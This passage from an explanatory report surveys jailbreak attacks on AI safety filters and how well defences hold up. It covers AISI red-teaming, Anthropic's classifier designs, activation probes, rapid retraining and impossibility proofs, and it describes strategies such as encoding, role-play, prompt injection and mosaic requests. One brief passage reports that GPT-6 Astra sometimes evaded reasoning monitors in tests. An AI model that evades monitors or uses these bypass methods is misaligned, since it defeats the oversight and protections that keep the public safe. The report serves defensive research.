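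Static attacks, however many are tried, cannot measure how a system would fare against an attacker who learns from its responses. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust targets, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. A static test is therefore better at exposing weak defenses than at confirming strong ones. FAR.AI likewise presents its own test as part of a minimum standard.

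The test also doesn't cover agents that use tools or work through long tasks, because the attacks reached each model as a chat message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up.

### When experts adapt to the target

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, uses experts who adjust their attacks to each target. By the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, its staff had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

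Finding these jailbreaks had become much harder for some models. The Institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. On the older model, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the resulting attack succeeded 98% of the time. Known attacks no longer worked on the newer, better-defended model. Developing a new one took an expert more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and it succeeded 89% of the time.

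The comparison covers only two models, and Davies, whose team at the Institute made it, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". An expert may get lucky or may have learned something useful from an earlier target. Davies also says attackers' methods have improved along with the defenses. If so, the 40-fold figure may understate how much stronger the newer defenses were.

Progress was as uneven as in FAR.AI's test. The Institute's experts needed 30 minutes to jailbreak one recent model for biological misuse and five hours to jailbreak another. On a single model, they needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes to find one for another kind of harmful request. Jailbreaking an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, took 20 minutes. Users who run such a model themselves can remove its filters, so they don't need an attack that gets past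 the filters.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. In a straight-line fit, GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the improvement in robustness to companies' deliberate investment in measures such as separate classifiers and additional safety training.

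The Institute points out that greater capability can make a system easier to attack if the defenses don't keep up. For example, the model may understand a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't, and Form attacks exploit this gap.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute reported an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The report shows that a system can withstand every known static attack and still be vulnerable to a search that adapts to it. It was published months before FAR.AI tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show that either model would fail in the same way.

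## Defences aimed at whole strategies

When a company learns that an attack got past its filter, it can block that exact text or fix the weakness that let it through. Blocking the text is quick, but the attacker only has to reword it. If the filter missed the attack because it did not check the request and the reply together, checking them together may also stop unreported attacks that rely on the same weakness.

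Many fixes fall between blocking one wording of an attack and blocking the whole strategy. Training a filter on examples of an attack may teach it the strategy or only the wording, and the company training it can't tell which until someone tries new wording. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, several filters that seemed almost immune to a published attack let many reworded versions through.

Anthropic has documented in unusual detail one attempt to defend against whole strategies. In early 2025 it published a design for filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then found strategies that defeated the design, and published a replacement in January 2026.

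### Written rules and two filters

The process starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another automated process generates new attacks. To cover a new subject, Anthropic can edit the list and generate more training examples without waiting for real attacks.

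*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with two filters, one for the request and one for the reply. As the model writes, the output filter estimates after each token how likely the finished reply is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply. The output filter doesn't see the request, so an encoded reply could look harmless to it. Anthropic therefore trained the input filter to block requests that try to set up an encoding.

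Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered a reward of up to $15,000. 183 of them actively took part and spent an estimated 4,700 hours (the true figure could be anywhere from about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine reports contained answers to more than six.

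Even a perfect filter can fail if the software around it has a bug. In one report, an attack seemed to succeed completely, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter flagged the reply.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for practical use. A later version had a longer list of permitted content, new thresholds and smaller filters. In Anthropic's test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

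The filters also blocked over 95% of attacks that used techniques Anthropic had left out when it disguised the training examples, so they seem to have learned more than a list of known disguises. That figure may be slightly optimistic, because Anthropic chose thresholds that caught as many of its collected jailbreaks as possible within fixed limits on false alarms. The filters improved when Anthropic used larger models, more training examples or more kinds of disguise.

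### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The challenge had eight questions and lasted a week. The 339 people who passed at least the first level spent roughly 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four $55,000 in total. The most successful strategies included disguised text, role-play and prompt injection, which mainly attack Form, Context and Independence.

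The prototype had withstood a similar amount of effort, but it refused far more harmless requests. The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, so participants could keep working on a weakness once they found it.

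### Showing the filter the whole exchange

In later tests of the two-filter design, Anthropic found the reconstruction and output obfuscation attacks described earlier. Both exploited the fact that one filter received only the request and the other only the reply.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then checks the reply a batch of tokens at a time, along with the request and the earlier conversation. The system stores the classifier's calculations on earlier text so it doesn't have to repeat them for each batch.

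Checking a request and its reply together removes the Scope assumption for harm that is split between the two. It also helps against some Form attacks, because the model often reassembles a disguised request in its reply. However, it can't detect harm spread over several accounts, and it doesn't supply the facts that Context attacks rely on the filter not having.

Human attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that got the model to answer at least six of the eight questions) in 695,000 attempts on the old design, compared with 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

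Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier by having an existing type of input filter read whole exchanges, with no special training, so seeing more text probably explains much of the improvement. But some of the improvement may have come from using a more capable filter, because the model that now reads replies is larger than the old output filter. The larger model also made the new design use about 50% more compute.

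### Making it affordable

The two-stage cascade described earlier, in which a small filter selects what a larger one checks, reduces the compute needed. Together with newer models and more efficient software, it cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. Attackers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as before.

The cascade isn't aimed at any particular strategy, and attackers can exploit it because an attack that fools the small filter never reaches the large one. Anthropic set the small filter's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal collection, but a new kind of attack might still score below it.

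None of the attacks found in the reward program got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail to count as universal. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Reading the model's activations

The final system replaces the cascade's small first filter with a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. For each token t, the probe calculates

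z<sub>t</sub> = w · x<sub>t</sub> + b

Here x<sub>t</sub> contains the activations from every layer of the model at that token, and w and b are learned, as in the simple probe described earlier. Unlike that probe, this one scores every token separately, so it can stop a reply partway through.

Scoring every token makes false alarms more likely, because a single odd token could stop a harmless reply. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

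s<sub>t</sub> = (z<sub>t</sub> + z<sub>t−1</sub> + … + z<sub>t−15</sub>) / 16

probability of harm = σ(s<sub>t</sub>)

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each. On its own, the last token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 is about −1.4, which gives only 20%. If all 16 tokens scored 3, the probability would be 95%. In use, the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

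Training is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful reply may start with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat harmless openings as signs of harm. Cunningham and colleagues weighted each token's error in proportion to e<sup>s<sub>t</sub></sup>. If s<sub>t</sub> averages −2 in one part of an exchange and 3 in another, a token in the second part gets about 150 times as much weight. The probe can then classify the opening as harmless without much penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weights heavily penalize any part that the probe confidently classifies as harmful.

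The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It did better than the cascade's small filter and almost as well as the large one, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The paper estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs only about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion weights.

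When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the text classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. A strongly positive score from one detector can therefore outweigh a mildly negative score from the other.

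The probe mainly addresses attacks on Form and Independence, which, as explained earlier, affect probes less than guard models. The text classifier is still a language model, but manipulating it is no longer enough to determine the verdict.

### When a second detector helps

In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe and a text classifier together let fewer attacks through than two text classifiers did. They set every combination to flag the same share of ordinary conversations, so none could catch more attacks just by being stricter. The probe's scores also correlated less with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. All of these detectors learned from similar examples, so shared training data can't fully explain why filters make the same mistakes.

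Suppose two filters each miss a share p of attacks, and the system blocks an exchange if either filter flags it. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the formula for combined filters given earlier becomes

share that pass both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0, and 5.5% do when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1, both filters miss the same 10%, so the second blocks no additional attacks.

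Dividing by p gives the transfer rate:

transfer rate = p + ρ(1 − p)

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks (p) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, the transfer rate is 55%, meaning that 55% of the attacks that pass the first filter also pass the second. If both filters improve until they miss only 1% but ρ stays at 0.5, the transfer rate falls only to 50.5%. The second filter would then stop about half of the attacks that pass the first, compared with 99% if their misses were uncorrelated. For good filters, the benefit of adding another therefore depends almost entirely on the correlation.

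A second filter also adds false alarms. If two filters each flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges, together they flag between 0.1% and 0.2%. To get back to 0.1%, the operator may have to raise both thresholds, which makes each filter miss more attacks. Suppose each now misses 13%. With ρ at 0.5, both miss 7.3%, which is still better than one filter that misses 10%. With ρ at 0.8, both miss 10.7%, so the operator would have done better with one filter. (Filters that miss the same attacks may also share false alarms, and then the thresholds need less adjustment.)

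A cascade, by contrast, blocks only what both stages flag, so an attack gets through if it fools either one. If each of two stages misses 10% of attacks and their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the cascade misses 14.5%. Operators can accept this design if the first stage's threshold is low enough that it misses very little.

### How strong the evidence is

The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 with blocking turned off, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

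The table compares the four designs. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published counts, treating each vulnerability as an independent discovery.

| Design | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 (95% interval) | Computing cost, old design = 100 | Share of real traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) | 100 | 0.073% |
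| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

All four intervals overlap. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The final system's result could therefore be partly luck.

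The evidence is better for the three newer designs taken together. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts on them, less than half the old design's rate. If all four designs were equally vulnerable, a difference this large in favor of the newer ones would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The counts can't show which newer design is the most secure.

The tests also took place under different conditions. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. It gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier to develop. Participants no longer used up credits with each attempt, which may have encouraged more careless attempts. That would lower the rate even if the filter were no stronger.

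The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change matters little, because earlier tests showed that the filters accounted for most of the system's robustness.

Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, which is a further reason for caution. For the final system, the paper reports only what participants in the reward program found in the time they chose to spend.

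The reduction in computation is much clearer, since it doesn't depend on a handful of discoveries. The reduction in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

### Retraining from a few examples

A company can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to make each success short-lived. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed retraining a filter after seeing only a few examples of a new attack. In their main test, they took one successful example of each of six strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained a guard model on the imitations and on harmless requests.

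The retrained guard model cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for variants that the researchers had held back. Much of this improvement came from the imitations. Across the two groups, 12% of attacks succeeded against a guard model trained only on the original examples, compared with 1.3% against one trained on all the imitations.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to match the attacks. After seeing one example of each strategy, the model wrote patterns that reduced the success of similar attacks more than 15-fold, but they did much worse than the retrained guard model on the held-back variants. Training on many imitations apparently taught the guard model something about each strategy, while the patterns depended more on the wording of the attacks.

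The researchers prepared the variants in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the retrained guard model would perform against someone trying to defeat it. Rapid response also requires somebody to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slower check could find harmful replies after users had received them. They warn that rapid response is poorly suited to cases where a single answer can cause great harm, and say it works better where an attacker needs a long series of answers.

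In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to detect new attacks automatically. In a preliminary test, Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but between 12% and 50% of the same requests when they were disguised, depending on which of three disguises was used. Their small filter measures how far a prompt's activations are from those of its training examples. If the distance is large, the filter treats the prompt as a possible new attack and updates some of its weights. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard.

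This filter detected 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged as unfamiliar jailbreaks were correctly identified. The second figure would probably be much lower in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare. Measuring distance is also better suited to detecting Form attacks than Context attacks, which may look like ordinary text.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, make a similar objection and describe a system that Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, has used since April 2026 to update a guard model with 1.7 billion weights. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples, and language models then write about 4,000 training examples.

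Half of these examples are harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, many of the harmless examples are ordinary requests rewritten in the style of the attack, so that the guard model doesn't learn to treat the style itself as dangerous. For a new harmful subject, they are legitimate questions about the same subject. The system also adjusts the mix according to the current guard model's mistakes. For example, if the model tends to block harmless text of the new kind, its next training set focuses on correcting that.

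The system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. These are the company's own figures and cover threats that had already been discovered, so they are weak evidence of how long an attack might go unnoticed.

Retraining can keep up with attacks more easily if they change slowly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that universal jailbreaks tend to evolve gradually, so a filter trained on recent attacks should recognize many of the next ones. For radically new attacks, it proposes a separate detector that looks for signs that a model is breaking its safety policy rather than for familiar text. In a recent example of retraining, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 after a report of a successful technique.

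### What FAR.AI recommends

Timm and colleagues base their five technical recommendations on their own experience attacking models and on defenses that companies have described publicly. They did not test the recommendations against each other.

Two defences would let a company detect harm that the final reply disguises. A monitor can read the model's reasoning, the working notes that many models write before they answer, or it can use probes on the model's activations. Both address the Form strategy, because the model may work in plain language before it encodes its answer.

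A model's reasoning may become less useful for detecting misuse as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that pushed it to do so. Those tests concerned the model's own misbehavior, but a monitor for misuse would have the same difficulty if a jailbreak could change how the model reasons.

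FAR.AI also recommends independent filters on requests and replies. These should handle common encodings, structured data and text inside images, and take the conversation's history into account. FAR.AI advises against relying on text filters alone. Anthropic's results suggest that a filter on replies should also receive the request, which FAR.AI's recommendations don't rule out.

The fourth recommendation is that developers train the guarded model to put the company's instructions above the user's, so that a user can't switch off its safety rules. The last is to test combinations of techniques as well as single ones, and to turn each jailbreak that testers find into a reusable template for future tests.

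None of the five supplies the missing facts that Context attacks rely on, and none makes repeated attempts harder.

### Comparable filters at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has made similar changes. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company added classifiers that read activations to detect cyber misuse of GPT-5.6 and extended its safeguards to cover more of the universal jailbreaks found by automated red-teaming. It retests old jailbreaks before new releases and runs a 24-hour response program for new ones. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it also made its safeguards better at using information from several conversations, which addresses part of the Scope problem.

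OpenAI's published jailbreak results are more informative about the model than about these filters, because the tests in the system card ran without the model's production classifiers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests use fixed prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so lower scores for older models were to be expected. To check that Astra hadn't simply learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker model that wasn't used in Astra's training.

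A later outside test shows how a filter can make up for a failure in refusal training. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model tested before its November 2026 release. An early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in one test about evading biological screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them, so a company that tested only the complete system would not have noticed the problem. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in that test even without the classifiers.

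There is less evidence about Google's defences. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but outsiders can't tell whether those attacks evaded Google DeepMind's probes against cyber misuse or were never checked by them.

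## Whether any filter could be secure

By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Better engineering might change that, or some attacks might always get through. Two groups of researchers have tried to settle the question with proofs. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that blocking harmful replies is a computer security problem that better machine learning cannot solve. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to argue that a filter can't protect a model with much more computing power than the filter has.

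A proof of this kind shows that an attack must exist if certain premises hold. It may not show how hard the attack is to find, and the premises may not describe the filters that companies use.

### Judging a program by its behavior

A company may want to block model-written programs that would do damage when run. Glukhov and colleagues point out that no filter can always identify these programs correctly. They rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can examine every possible program and always determine which kind it is.

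No filter can correctly judge every program. A program could run a calculation and do damage only if the calculation ends. To judge every such program correctly, a filter would have to determine whether any given calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this in every case.

The argument applies only to a filter that judges programs by their behavior and never makes a mistake in either direction. It also assumes programs with unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. Glukhov and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the theorem "does not technically apply" in practice, but note that checking programs is still hard, as the long struggle against computer viruses shows.

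Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some procedure can always determine whether a text breaks the filter's policy. A ban on listed phrases meets this condition, but no procedure can always determine whether a program would ever perform a harmful action. Any filter that tries to ban such programs will therefore misjudge infinitely many texts.

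If replies have a maximum length, however, a perfect filter exists in principle, because the number of possible replies is finite and the filter could be a list of the forbidden ones. Nobody could write that list, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>500</sup> possible replies of just 100 tokens.

A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any policy and any pattern of ordinary use, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks as small a share of permitted texts as the operator chooses. This filter approves a finite list of common harmless texts and blocks everything else, but it is difficult to know which texts belong on the list.

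The operator of an AI agent may not need to predict what a program will do. A monitor that can see and stop every action can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions, such as deleting a database. This doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon.

### Replies in a private code

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument covers replies of limited length on any subject. It assumes that the model can put its reply into any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter has access only to the reply, not to the code. It also assumes that if a reply is forbidden, so is any coded version that the user can decode.

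Under these premises, a filter has to allow every reply or none. For any allowed reply and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden reply into the allowed one. The filter can't determine whether the allowed reply is innocent or coded, so the rule requires the filter to block it. The same reasoning applies to every other allowed reply.

The proof's weak point is that it permits any code. A code that turned one particular weapon recipe into a bread recipe would have to contain the weapon recipe, so a user who could describe the code would already have the answer. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge in *Position* (2024), a later version of their paper, that attackers usually don't know which replies a filter allows, so they need a general code. General codes tend to produce odd-looking text, which a filter can learn to detect.

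This result seems to contradict Amer and colleagues' claim that a perfect filter must exist when replies have a maximum length, but the two papers define a policy differently. Amer and colleagues define it as a fixed set of forbidden texts. Under Glukhov and colleagues' definition, whether a text is forbidden depends on what its reader can decode.

### Assembling permitted pieces

Glukhov and colleagues' third argument generalizes the Scope attacks described earlier by having the attacker request each harmless part in a separate conversation. They call these requests Mosaic Prompts. An attacker can divide any forbidden text into pieces so small that a useful model has to allow them.

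The argument assumes that the user knows what to ask for and how to combine the parts. For example, any model will print the letters of the alphabet, but they help only someone who already knows what to write with them.

In the most extreme version of the argument, a filter allows only two different replies. Each reply can still answer a yes-or-no question, which conveys one bit of information, so enough replies could convey any text. This assumes that no filter on requests blocks the questions. Even then, the attack could be too slow to be practical. At 8 bits per character, a 3,000-character answer would take 24,000 exchanges, or about eight months at 100 a day, though compressing the text would shorten this.

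Glukhov and colleagues suggest allowing only requests and replies on a pre-approved list, though this would make the model little more than a lookup table. They also suggest borrowing access controls from computer security, so that text from untrusted sources can't reach sensitive data or tools.

### Hiding a request behind a calculation

Ball and colleagues' argument relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996. A sender can quickly lock a message so that opening it takes a chosen number of steps. The steps must run one after another, so using more computers doesn't make opening it faster. Researchers widely assume that secure time-lock puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it.

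The theorem has three other premises. The filter has much less computing power than the model. Whoever trains the filter can try out requests on the model but can't look inside it. Finally, harmless requests are varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.

Under these premises, Ball and colleagues prove that a model exists that will find and answer a harmful request hidden inside an ordinary-looking prompt, and that no fast filter can tell this prompt from a harmless one. A fast filter that could tell them apart could also break the time-lock puzzle, which the first premise rules out.

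The theorem concerns a model designed for the proof, with a special mode for finding and answering hidden requests. Ball and colleagues conceded in 2025 that its behavior may be "contrived". In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside body's filter would have to work on any model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good answer for a regulator that can't inspect the models it wants to filter, but it is less convincing for a company that filters its own model, because the company has no reason to build in such a mode.

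Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) say in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, that the theorem does not show that any particular deployed model can be jailbroken. They describe the attacker and the model as collaborating, whereas Ball and colleagues say the attack needs no collusion. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the attacker needs no secret from the model but does need a model that someone built to look for hidden requests.

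An ordinary model might be unable to do the necessary calculation. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) shows that models writing one token at a time need either a large internal state or outside help for many standard cryptographic tasks. A tool for running code might provide that help. Attackers can also use much simpler disguises that ordinary models can read, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the filter will miss these.

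### How much weaker the filter has to be

In the theorem, a filter has "much less computing power" than the model if it takes far fewer than t<sup>ε</sup> steps, where t is the number of steps the model takes to produce each token and ε is a constant between 0 and 1. If t is 10<sup>12</sup> and ε is 0.5, the limit is a million steps, or one millionth of the model's computation. If ε is 0.9, the limit is about 6%. The theorem doesn't give the value of ε, so a company can't use it to determine whether a filter that uses a few percent of the model's computation is too weak.

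Only sequential steps count, so a hundred small filters running in parallel do no better than one. The theorem also applies to a cascade, because a weak first filter has no basis for passing a hidden request to the stronger one.

Ball and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the filter is weaker than the model. An operator with an equally capable filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would also have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. The first reason applies only if the operator distrusts the model. A company that trusts its model but not its users could use a second copy of the model as a filter, at roughly double the cost. The theorem doesn't rule out this filter, though Marinov and Fitzgerald note that attackers might still find inputs that fool it.

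In their 2025 version, Ball and colleagues also prove results that cover filters more powerful than the model. These results require the model to help the attacker, either by sharing a secret with the attacker or by publishing a key that the attacker uses.

### Filters that see more than the request

The arguments cover different kinds of filter. (Rice's theorem is not in the table because it applies whatever the filter sees, as long as the filter must judge every possible program perfectly.)

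| What the filter sees | Private code | Separate pieces | Hidden calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | Not covered | Covered | Covered, if the filter is much weaker than the model |
| Reply only | Covered | Covered | Covered, if the harm takes too long to assess |
| Request and reply together | Not covered | Covered, if the pieces are in separate conversations | Covered, if the harm takes too long to assess |
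| The model's activations | Not covered | Covered, if the pieces are in separate conversations | Not covered |

Glukhov and colleagues say their private-code result doesn't apply to filters that receive the request and reply together. An exchange classifier may therefore receive the user's instructions for the code, but it could still fail to interpret them.

Ball and colleagues' second theorem covers filters that check a model's replies, even if the filters have more computing power than the model. Under the theorem, there is a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell harmful replies from harmless ones. The main premise is that assessing the harm takes far more time than the filter has. They acknowledge that filtering replies is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company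 away from certain clients.

A plainly written weapon recipe isn't a case of this kind, because a filter can read it as well as a user can. A reply could hide the recipe behind a long calculation, but then the user would have to do the calculation too, and the one in the proof would take too long for any real user to finish. An easier calculation would let a determined user read the recipe, but any filter that spent the same amount of time could read it too. The theorem is therefore more relevant to harm that only becomes apparent after people act on a reply.

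Neither group's theorems cover probes, which read a model's activations. Glukhov and colleagues leave out all methods that read a model's internals because they think such methods can't offer clear guarantees. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the internals, which a probe has. A model has to recover a hidden request to answer it, so its activations may reveal a request that the text conceals. A filter that reads the model's reasoning could also detect the request if the model writes down what it has decoded, though a model built to deceive might defeat both methods.

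Probes also weaken the practical conclusion of Ball and colleagues (2026) that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability, because a probe that needs little computing power of its own can benefit from the model's. Their theorems show that outside filters with far fewer resources than the model can fail, but not that equal resources are necessary or would be enough.

A filter could rewrite a request before it reaches the model, which might destroy any message hidden in it. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails if the hidden message can survive the kinds of edit the filter makes. Their proof uses ideas from watermarking, which puts hidden signals in text to show where it came from. No known watermark survives every possible edit, so the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that rewrites requests freely. But a filter that rewrites more freely is more likely to change what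 honest users asked.

### Capability loss, retries and unreadable text

Ball and colleagues' first theorem uses a specially built model that answers a hidden request as well as the original model would answer the same request made openly. The proof therefore assumes that hiding a request causes no loss of capability. Such a loss provides some protection, but that protection is shrinking as models improve.

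Neither group's theorems include a limit on attempts. In the case that Ball and colleagues construct, a limit wouldn't help because the first attempt succeeds. A limit would help against an attacker who needs thousands of pieces or has to search for a working prompt.

A filter could also block any text it can't interpret, but this doesn't help against the hidden requests in Ball and colleagues' proof, which read like ordinary text. But their theorem depends on the filter accepting varied requests, so an operator can avoid it by accepting only a few fixed ones. For example, a bank's chatbot that offers a menu of ten questions leaves almost no room for a hidden request.

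Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 defense that Goldwasser, who later worked on the filtering proofs, and her colleagues designed for classifiers in general. The defender looks for two rules that give the same answers on all the training examples but different answers on the new input. If it finds such a pair, it declines to answer. Otherwise, its answer is correct even when an attacker chose the input, provided the defender could have learned the correct rule. For a filter facing time-lock puzzles, the correct rule involves solving the puzzle, so a weak filter could never learn it.

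### Imperfect or cheap to defeat

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any filter-based system, now or in the future. This claim is broader than the theorem, which concerns much weaker filters around a specially built model. The theorem also doesn't establish how hard a hole is to find in any real system. Most encryption has a hole in this sense, since anyone could break it by trying every key, but it is secure because that would take too long.

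Glukhov and colleagues' argument from Rice's theorem supports only the claim that no filter can be perfect. They acknowledge that attackers may not be able to find the cases a filter must get wrong, so demanding perfection may be too strict. They consider it more dangerous to hide content in a private code or split it into separate pieces, because attackers could use these methods reliably.

Ball and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which writing a hidden request takes about as much computation as writing a harmless one. For the model they construct, defeating any sufficiently weak outside filter therefore takes little computation. They prove that such a model can exist, but not that companies' models are like it. None of these proofs shows that every filter can be defeated with little computation.

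Only tests can show how much effort it takes to get past a filter. In a small experiment, Ball and colleagues tried 1,097 jailbreak prompts from a public benchmark on two guard models. About 34% got past Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past ShieldGemma. The prompts didn't hide anything behind a long calculation, so the results show that these filters were weak but aren't evidence that the theorem explains why. The AI Security Institute also found that one of the two models it compared was far harder to jailbreak than the other, a difference that an impossibility proof can't show.

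Amer and colleagues give a formula that separates the two questions. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden reply past the filter, and λ the smallest loss that such a reply causes. Then

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack. If 10% of attacks succeed, there will be 100 successful attacks in every ten million uses. If the operator cuts the success rate to 0.1%, there will be only one, although the filter is still imperfect.

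An impossibility theorem can show that σ is above zero for at least one possible attacker, but only testing can estimate its size for a particular attacker. When no filter can enforce a policy perfectly, Amer and colleagues recommend setting a maximum error rate, measured for a stated kind of use and attacker, instead of requiring that a system "never" produce something.

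## How serious a bypass is, and who decides

Since every filter may let some attacks through, companies and governments need a way to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one. They had no agreed way to do this in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on a leading model over one reported bypass. The model's developer argued that the bypass was too narrow to matter.

### The export controls on Fable 5

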